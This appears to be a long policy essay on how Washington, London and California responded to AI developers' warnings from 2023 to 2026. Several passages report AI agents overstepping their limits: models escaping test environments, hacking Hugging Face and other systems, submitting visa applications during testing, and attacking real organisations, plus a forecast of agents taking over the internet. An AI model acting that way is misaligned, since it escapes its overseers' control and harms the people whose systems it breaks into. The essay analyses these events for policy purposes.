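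Several senators, including Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a new federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Altman had proposed such an agency, but the senators also had their own reasons. Blumenthal and Durbin regretted that Congress had not regulated social media in time. Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the public had barely heard of the technology. Fortune (2023) reported that worries about misinformation, copyright and jobs had already brought Altman and other chief executives to the White House that month. It also reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Congress never created the agency.

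### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with more than 100 professors of AI. The statement was a single sentence with no evidence or proposed policy, which made it easy for people to sign and for politicians to quote.

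António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded within two weeks. In *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers" and that the world must take them seriously. He also asked people not to let AI distract them from the harm that online hate and lies were already doing. He favoured an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but only the UN's member states could create it, and they have not done so.

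Guterres had also reacted to the technology itself, saying in July 2023 that generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him, although he had been following AI for years (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*).

The statement could not have prompted the European Commission to propose its AI Act, which it did in April 2021. But von der Leyen (2023) quoted the statement in September 2023 to introduce a newer idea, a global panel on AI like the one that reviews climate science for governments.

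### Britain builds its own assessor

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was the clearest of any leader in citing insiders' warnings as a reason to act. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Sunak and the three heads, lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. About a week after the extinction statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

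In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement and said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He admitted that some experts thought the worst would never happen, and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He then announced the AI Safety Institute, saying that only the developers were testing their models and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

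Sunak accepted that the danger the developers warned of might be grave, but he did not take their word for how large it was. He thought their warnings justified creating an official assessor, which should be independent of the developers because they had a conflict of interest.

The warnings probably did more to change the purpose of Britain's AI taskforce funding than to produce it. The government had announced the £100 million in April, before Altman's testimony, the extinction statement or Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. The original aim was largely to help Britain build and adopt its own AI models. In June, Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently called in the Financial Times for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce turned to safety and became the AI Safety Institute in November.

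### A footnote in the official assessment

Shortly before the summit, Britain published a three-part assessment of AI risk, one part of which drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The government had begun consulting more than 50 experts for this work in April, before the extinction statement, so the statement did not prompt it.

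But in the part of the UK government's *Frontier AI* on capabilities and risks, officials cited the extinction statement as evidence of many experts' concern that a loss of control over AI could be permanent and catastrophic. They also cited Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and pointed out that the three chief executives had signed the statement. They wrote that many other experts thought a loss of control very unlikely, citing an article by two critics of AI hype.

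Readers who already knew the statement therefore gained little new evidence from this passage, though the footnote let them see that. Other parts of the assessment relied on different evidence. On manipulation, for example, officials described an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated AI model and agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often afterwards.

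At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the risks of the most advanced AI and promised more shared research. In the chair's summary, the UK government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

None of this restricted the developers. Sunak said it was "hard to regulate something if you don't fully understand it", according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. That is a reasonable argument for testing models first, but it doesn't indicate how much a government needs to understand before it regulates.

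### Biden's order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, during the Bletchley summit, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute.

Biden's order is weaker evidence of insiders' influence than Sunak's speech. The order opens with fraud, discrimination, disinformation and national security, and does not mention extinction. It does cover models that could escape human control through deception, a danger that safety researchers at the developers had often raised. But Biden's concern about AI did not come only from experts. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

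Seven companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House in July 2023, so officials had also been talking to insiders in private. The public record does not show how much those conversations mattered.

### The State Department's 200 interviews

The State Department paid Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, $250,000 for a report on AI risk, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Work began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* reports. Neither ChatGPT nor the warnings of 2023 could therefore have prompted the commission, though both could have influenced the report.

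The firm interviewed more than 200 people. CNN's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that they included top executives of leading AI companies, cybersecurity researchers, experts on weapons of mass destruction and national security officials.

In March 2024, Gladstone published the result, *Defense in Depth*, in which Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned that in the worst case advanced AI could threaten humanity with extinction. They wanted Congress to ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above the level used for the best models of the time, according to a TIME passage quoted by OODA Loop. Claims Journal (2024) adds that the plan would later extend these rules to other countries.

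The State Department declined to endorse the report. Its first page says that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the department or the government. An official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. Many readers may have missed this, since the headline of TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* attributed the warning to a "Government-Commissioned Report". Anyone who believed the warning because they thought the government endorsed it was mistaken about the endorsement.

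Critics were unsure what the interviews proved. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report*, welcomed the detailed plan and thought the official format might help newcomers take the arguments seriously. But he doubted the report would persuade an informed sceptic, and he thought its computing limits were too strict. Someone from Gladstone replied that the strictest limit was only an example.

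Who was interviewed also matters. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that friends at the leading developers, including OpenAI, had helped to shape the authors' views. Such friends can be excellent sources, but friends tend to share each other's worries. If the authors found interviewees through them, 200 interviews could provide far fewer than 200 independent opinions.

The third author, Mark Beall, set up a political fundraising group for AI safety around the time the report appeared. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* connects this to a dispute about effective altruism, a movement whose followers had gained influence in Washington's AI debates. This gave readers who distrusted the movement a reason to dismiss the report without checking its claims.

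Congress did not pass the limit on computing power or create the agency. The official commission brought the insiders' fears a lot of press attention but had few other publicly visible effects.

### The turn of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised this in its platform the previous summer, arguing that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump could therefore revoke the order without concluding that the insiders were wrong about extinction.

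The next AI summit took place in Paris that February. Less than two weeks earlier, Bengio and his colleagues had published the first International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Sunak's proposal for a panel modelled on the one for climate change. Governments now had a far more thorough assessment than they'd had at Bletchley, but they paid it less attention. France had named the meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI. Vice President Vance dismissed worries about safety at the summit, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

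Days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. The Labour Party had won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Its government published a plan for growth through AI in January 2025 but introduced no bill to set those rules that year.

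In June, the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name and became CAISI. A month later, the White House published its AI Action Plan. In an excerpt reprinted by the think tank CNAS (2025), the administration says America must win a race for global dominance in AI. In *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) found that people who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible had almost entirely displaced the Biden-era ethics and safety specialists. She guessed that those specialists would regain influence only if something went wrong and the public pushed back.

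The developers had changed their message too. In a submission for the plan, OpenAI stressed competition with China and asked for protection from state laws. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI, though he had suggested licensing two years earlier. Lobbying may therefore explain some of the change in policy. The White House largely agreed to executives' requests for fewer rules in 2025, although their requests for licensing in 2023 had not succeeded.

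Belief in the danger persisted even as the rules collapsed. The campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 British lawmakers and told them about the developers' own warnings. According to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, one in three then publicly backed a campaign that described AI as an extinction risk and called for regulation. These lawmakers had all agreed to a meeting, and ControlAI did not test whether they would have backed the campaign without hearing about the developers' warnings. In the United States, an advocate counts 40 members of Congress, still only about 7%, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023 (*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*).

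Some of what governments built in 2023 also survived. Both institutes remained after the leaders who founded them left office, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists model evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities. But Biden's reporting requirement was gone. Testing institutes cost little and are also useful to a government concerned mainly with China and cyberattacks, so the institutes' survival is weak evidence that officials still had the insiders' warnings in mind.

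### California refuses, then agrees

In California, insiders asked for a particular law, SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers if they broke the rules and a catastrophe followed.

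OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of these companies and Elon Musk's xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. They warned that the most powerful models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Many of them took a risk by contradicting their own employers, so their letter was stronger evidence of sincere concern than "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed in 2026.

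Newsom vetoed the bill, which the insiders had supported, on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he accepted their concern, agreeing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill. It is unclear how much each of these considerations influenced his decision.

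After vetoing SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report on AI policy from a group of academics. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It does not require the outside audits or shutdown controls that SB 1047 would have imposed.

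The governor's office presented SB 53 as building on the academics' recommendations, which makes it one of the period's clearest cases of a commissioned assessment leading to a law. Insiders may have influenced it indirectly, since the academics recommended protection for whistleblowers a year after the "Right to Warn" letter had asked companies for something similar. But Wiener had removed much of what the industry disliked, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill before Newsom signed it. Because the new rules were weaker, Newsom could have signed the bill without finding the warnings any more credible than before.

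Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill, so support for deregulation in Washington had limits even then.

### When the disaster does not come

As early as 2023, some people who feared AI worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. They reasoned that if dangerous systems were still decades away, politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue could look foolish by 2028, and their successors might ignore a later warning made when the danger was closer. Others replied that people would stay concerned because AI would keep advancing and causing visible problems, and that campaigners against nuclear war had kept the public's attention for decades without a nuclear war.

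Some forecasts were precise enough to test. Gladstone had privately asked technical staff at the developers for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, though Gladstone cautioned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened. If an official had initially thought the true chance was equally likely to be 20% or close to zero, she should still give the 20% figure a 44% chance of being right after that year. One uneventful year is weak evidence against a warning like this, but several in a row would be much stronger evidence.

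Politicians may not wait long before judging such warnings wrong. In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that no company's model had improved itself so quickly that it left the others behind. Many insiders had never predicted this would happen by 2025. Still, his post shows how an official who already opposed regulation could use the lack of a disaster as an argument against it. The post came seven months after the repeal of Biden's order, so it cannot explain that decision.

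Sunak risked less public trust than the critics of early warnings feared, because he had called the worst outcomes unlikely and uncertain. Caviola and colleagues found that people who say this keep more of the public's trust if nothing happens. He lost the 2024 election for reasons that had little to do with AI. In October 2025 he became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and said he would give the money to charity. Anyone who suspects that the developers captured the institute he founded can point to that job, although he took it nearly two years after founding the institute and more than a year after leaving office.

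## What Washington and London did after the warnings of 2026

US officials were already deciding which AI models the public could use when more than a thousand employees of AI developers appealed to the government in July 2026. Export controls had forced Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models in June. The administration then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. She found few rules and little transparency behind these decisions. So when Washington intervened again later in the year, it was partly continuing what it had begun before the appeal.

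### The employees' request

The employees published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools, according to the full text reprinted by thezvi.

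Such tools would have to show each company that its rivals had slowed down. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, also mentioned antitrust law, which can expose competitors to legal action if they agree among themselves to hold products back. Companies that wanted to slow down would therefore have a practical reason to involve the government.

The signatories included Dario Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House a year earlier, wrote that having no plan for slowing down would be negligent. thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was conspicuously missing. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 kept their names off the public list that akrolsmir copied. The total had reached 1,324 by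 the time Willison wrote about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic connected it to research published in June on AI that helps build its successors. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not commit the company to any action in July.

Nate Soares complained that the statement's wording was too soft. He wrote that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape from a test and hack a company, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. thezvi accepted the ambiguity for the sake of the extra signatures. But a statement that covers both dangers gives an official little help in judging an assessment of either one.

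Some state lawmakers adopted the employees' language but asked the companies to act first, whereas the employees had asked the government to. On 4 September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

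### The executives go further

On 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The July letter had requested the means to slow down if needed, but Amodei now wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He also called for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with him on social media.

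Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that had hacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes this warning and Altman's reply that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness. Altman said the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

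In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

Self-interest can explain support for a slowdown from both the leading company and the companies behind it, so looking for self-interest is a poor way to tell whether any of them was sincere. A slowdown could help the leader stay in front, which should have led its rivals to object. Altman and Musk instead supported one, but they might have hoped to use it to catch up.

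### "HOAX"

In his first response, on 13 September, President Donald Trump acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

The next day he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres was pleasing only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

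Senator Richard Durbin had made almost the same observation in 2023, but he was willing to consider a new agency, while Trump questioned the executives' business sense. If strict rules would ruin these companies, their requests for such rules go against their own interests, which gives a listener some reason to believe them. Trump accepted that the rules would ruin the companies but treated the requests as a reason not to believe them.

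His adviser David Sacks rejected the premise. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated campaign connected to the elections and to competition from open-source AI, which is closer to his earlier charge of regulatory capture. The two men therefore had incompatible reasons for dismissing the same warning, since strict rules could hardly both bankrupt Anthropic and protect it from competitors.

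Trump did not deny every danger. In the same series of posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. A person can fear that an AI model will help hackers and still think that stories about robots taking over are nonsense. Trump's "hoax" posts are therefore good evidence of his views on extinction but much weaker evidence of his government's views on cyberattacks.

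Other officials were more worried. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes an administration quietly splitting over whether to rein in AI. Senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The meetings therefore began before Amodei's essay appeared, which affects how much credit the essay deserves for what came next.

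### The accord

On 29 September, Trump hosted the heads of several AI companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. The other signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed to.

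The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies again. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
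| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements, and the companies did not agree on a deadline for the audits. The auditors check whether a company's controls work, but the minimum standards for those controls are internal, so a company with undemanding standards could pass. An official relying on that result would also need to see the standards.

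Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories had allowed for both readings by writing that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

The administration then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. A State Department spokesman told Semafor that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had adopted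 a charter and told developers to report such incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### Influence or deflection

The accord gave the insiders part of what they had asked for. Amodei wanted independent auditors, and 17 days after his essay six companies promised to hire them. The July letter's main request and the central demand of his essay were not met, because nothing in the four layers slows AI development or helps countries slow it together.

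There is a good case that the accord was meant to deflect pressure. Basu calls it a formal adoption of self-regulation in response to an alarming run of safety failures. Trump could appear with the industry's leaders five weeks before the midterm elections and show that he was doing something. The companies could show investors the same thing and avoid stricter rules. They were also on good terms with him. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with the president, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

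The administration kept the accord after the vote on 3 November, and officials set deadlines a month later, which suggests the accord was not only for the election. But voluntary deadlines are easy to set, and the first ones fall at the end of December. What the task force does about a company that misses one will be much better evidence of how serious it is.

The accord probably shows that the warnings had influence but were also deflected. They helped make it awkward for the White House to do nothing, but the industry and the president then agreed on something that neither found burdensome.

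Trump also relied on the executives' standing when he recommended the accord. He compared the accord to a constitution and said that "the biggest people in the world signed that". Two weeks earlier, he had questioned the judgement of some of the same people when they told him that AI was advancing dangerously fast. He gave their word more weight when it was reassuring, although under the theory of biased advice he should have done the opposite.

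### Congress and Amodei's second plan

Members of Congress wanted more than promises. In September, Basu wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) that agreement on federal AI regulation that year was almost unimaginable, and Congress had still not reached one by 4 December. By then there were three major proposals, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

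The congressional proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement similar to one Altman suggested in 2023 and rejected in 2025. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

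The SAFE AI Act is the closest to what the insiders wanted, because it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Before July, few people in Washington would have expected a draft with Republican support to include such a power. The bill's resemblance to what the insiders wanted suggests that their call for pacing had reached Congress. It is better evidence of influence than a sponsor quoting the July letter would be, since a politician can quote an insider to support a bill she had already written. But the liability provision looks more like a response to the summer's hacks than to anyone's forecast, and developers have little reason to welcome it.

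Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. Amodei's forecast about a takeover of the internet covers March to September 2027. Legislators who believed him would want at least the provisions about cyberattacks to start sooner.

In November, Amodei published his own outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but suggested that developers should wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

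The effect of such a wait depends on how quickly new models would otherwise arrive. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, adding 90 days would lengthen each cycle to nine months and cut the pace by a third, while adding 60 days would cut it by a quarter. Both figures are upper limits, because staff could keep working without the new model during the wait.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei's proposals do overlap with the SAFE AI Act, so a critic could say that the industry was writing its own rules. But the waiting period fits that charge poorly, because it would first bind the developer with the strongest model, which in November was probably Anthropic. The costs of mandatory assessments and resident evaluators fit it better, unless the law exempted small developers, as many rules Anthropic has supported do.

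### Burnham's line in the sand

In September, a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI law. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, chose to seek international agreement first. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published his announcement as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

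Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. According to Business Quarter, he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

His warning about a tipping point concerns the same danger as the July letter. Governments depend heavily on developers' word about this danger, because AISI cannot easily see how much of Anthropic's or OpenAI's research the companies' own models now do. The disclosures Burnham wants could give governments some of that information, provided someone checks them.

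Rishi Sunak had responded to the warnings of 2023 by building an official assessor, AISI. It had a good reputation when Burnham inherited it, and he had to decide what to do with its findings. Developers still gave AISI access to their models voluntarily, so when Burnham sought international support for independent checks, he was asking other countries to accept a principle that British law did not yet enforce.

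### Incidents, elections and share sales

The two governments might have made many of these decisions without any warnings. The most obvious alternative explanation is the series of incidents in which developers' models broke into other people's systems. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. Mascellino reports that Anthropic described four cases of its own, and that Meta disclosed a test in which a model got out of its intended environment.

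The accord's contents suggest that the incidents were the main influence on it. The companies promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what had just happened. They also mentioned biological and chemical threats. The task force's first action also followed an incident. If the insiders' forecasts had been the main influence, the accord would probably have dealt with AI that builds its own successors, the subject of both the July letter and Amodei's essay.

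The timing points slightly the other way. The White House signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and only two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay. But officials had been discussing guardrails for months, so they may have been finishing what they had started over the summer.

The effects of the incidents and the warnings are also hard to separate, because the hack prompted some of the warnings. An official persuaded by the hack alone would have supported the same policy even if no employee had spoken out.

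Insiders did affect what the public learned. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the public might have learned of a hack but not that AI agents had escaped from a test. Officials seem to have found such admissions more useful than forecasts.

Public opinion gave politicians another reason to act. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times cites, 73% of Americans were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Reuters conducted the poll from 17 to 20 September, just after the executives' calls and Trump's posts, so it cannot show how much of the concern the executives caused. Opposition to data centres, which voters associated with higher electricity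 bills, was a problem for Republicans regardless of what the industry said about extinction.

Share sales explain the companies' actions better than the government's. Anthropic's prospectus leaked in the same week as the accord, and its shares began trading in November. A company in that position benefits from a voluntary agreement that makes strict laws look less urgent. OpenAI, by contrast, put off its share offering. Altman said on the day of the accord that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. The delay may have cost OpenAI something, but not a great deal when so much private money was available, so it is limited evidence of the company's commitment to safety.

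### Whose warning, and to whom

Trump treated the warnings as an attack by his political opponents. He accused Democrats of stoking the panic and, as Basu reports, grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. In Congress, Democrats led the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, and the SAFE AI Act's one Republican backer was an exception.

Party loyalty can produce this pattern even if everyone reasons carefully. In a hypothetical example, two legislators each start with a 10% estimate that AI poses a grave risk. One thinks executives would call for a slowdown 60% of the time if the risk were grave and 20% of the time if it were not, so their call raises her estimate to 25%. The other thinks executives want rules for commercial reasons and would make the call 60% of the time in either case, so his estimate stays at 10%. Their estimates differ because they believe different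 things about the companies, and their parties strongly influence those beliefs.

Trump rejected Amodei's message even when Altman and Musk repeated it, which suggests that he didn't merely dislike the messenger. Axios describes Amodei as a villain to Trump's supporters, so his essay was easy to attack. But Altman had met Trump only the week before, on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas, and Musk had worked for him.

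Economic interest probably mattered more to Trump. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. Stocks slipped on 14 September because investors thought a slowdown would reduce demand for chips and data centres. Trump regards the boom as his own achievement, so he has a strong reason to want the warnings to be false. So does Huang, whose company sells most of those chips. Huang took a call from Trump on stage that day, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI.

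The administration's members shared a party and a president, but Republicans responsible for something AI could damage seem to have heard the warnings differently from those counting on AI to raise the stock market. Neither party nor money explains these divisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose responsibilities include banks, had worried for months about attacks on them. Outside government, Steve Bannon and other Trump allies had asked for mandatory tests.

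### Where the official testers were

The government's own testers played little part in this argument, especially in Washington, where CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Trump's posts, as quoted by the Associated Press and Axios, contain no test results and rely on comparisons with other supposed hoaxes and on his own intelligence. The accord leaves the checking to auditors that the companies will hire. All three proposals in Congress would create a new regulator in the department that already houses CAISI, which suggests that their sponsors did not think the centre was enough.

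AISI was saying much more. In August, a week after the July letter, it reported that agents had attacked real people and organisations during a test, which was probably the most alarming official finding of the year. An American legislator who wanted independent support for the employees' concerns could have found it in that report. The report and the letter were about different things, but the report at least came from people with no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. In September, though, Anthropic left a gap in that evidence by refusing to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, just as Amodei was asking for more outside checks.

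On 3 December the White House cited a reassuring official assessment. Members of the task force and the six companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries about cryptography did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That week US officials had urged organisations to move faster to new codes because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency told The Record that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published results on lattice cryptography.

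The companies' support adds little to this assessment. Outside cryptographers could examine the lattice results, but they could not examine unpublished discoveries. Anyone who wondered whether the reassurance was justified had to rely on the word of a government and companies that all wanted AI development to continue.

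## Whether other governments believe the warnings

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him and argues that the two governments should at least discuss slowing down together. Most American insiders who want a slowdown want one that includes China, so they need to persuade the Chinese government as well as their own.

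Chinese officials have an obvious reason to doubt the warnings. American companies lead the field, and a slowdown could keep them ahead for longer even if it applied equally to both countries. Suppose China's best models are 12 points behind on some test, but improve by 20 points a year while American models improve by 14. China would catch up in two years, or in four if both countries halved their speed.

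The leader's incentive grows as its lead shrinks. By March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford University figures cited in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). The Soviet Union was in a position similar to China's in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of them. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections.

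### Why domestic agreement can persuade a rival

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz (1998), in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, analysed a related problem about threats of war. A government that wants concessions has reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, so its rival can't simply believe its threats. Schultz's model adds an opposition party that hopes to win the next election. The opposition backs a threat if it expects a successful and popular war, because it does not want to have opposed a victory. If it expects the war to go badly, it objects so that it can benefit from the government's failure. It gains little by helping the government bluff, so the rival has good reason to believe a threat that both parties support and can suspect a bluff when the opposition objects.

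Schultz's later book, *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, reports historical evidence that fits the model. When a democracy started a crisis, its target was roughly 30% less likely to respond with military action than when a non-democracy did. He also examined 56 attempts to deter an attack on another country and found that democracies were especially successful when all their major opposition parties supported the threat.

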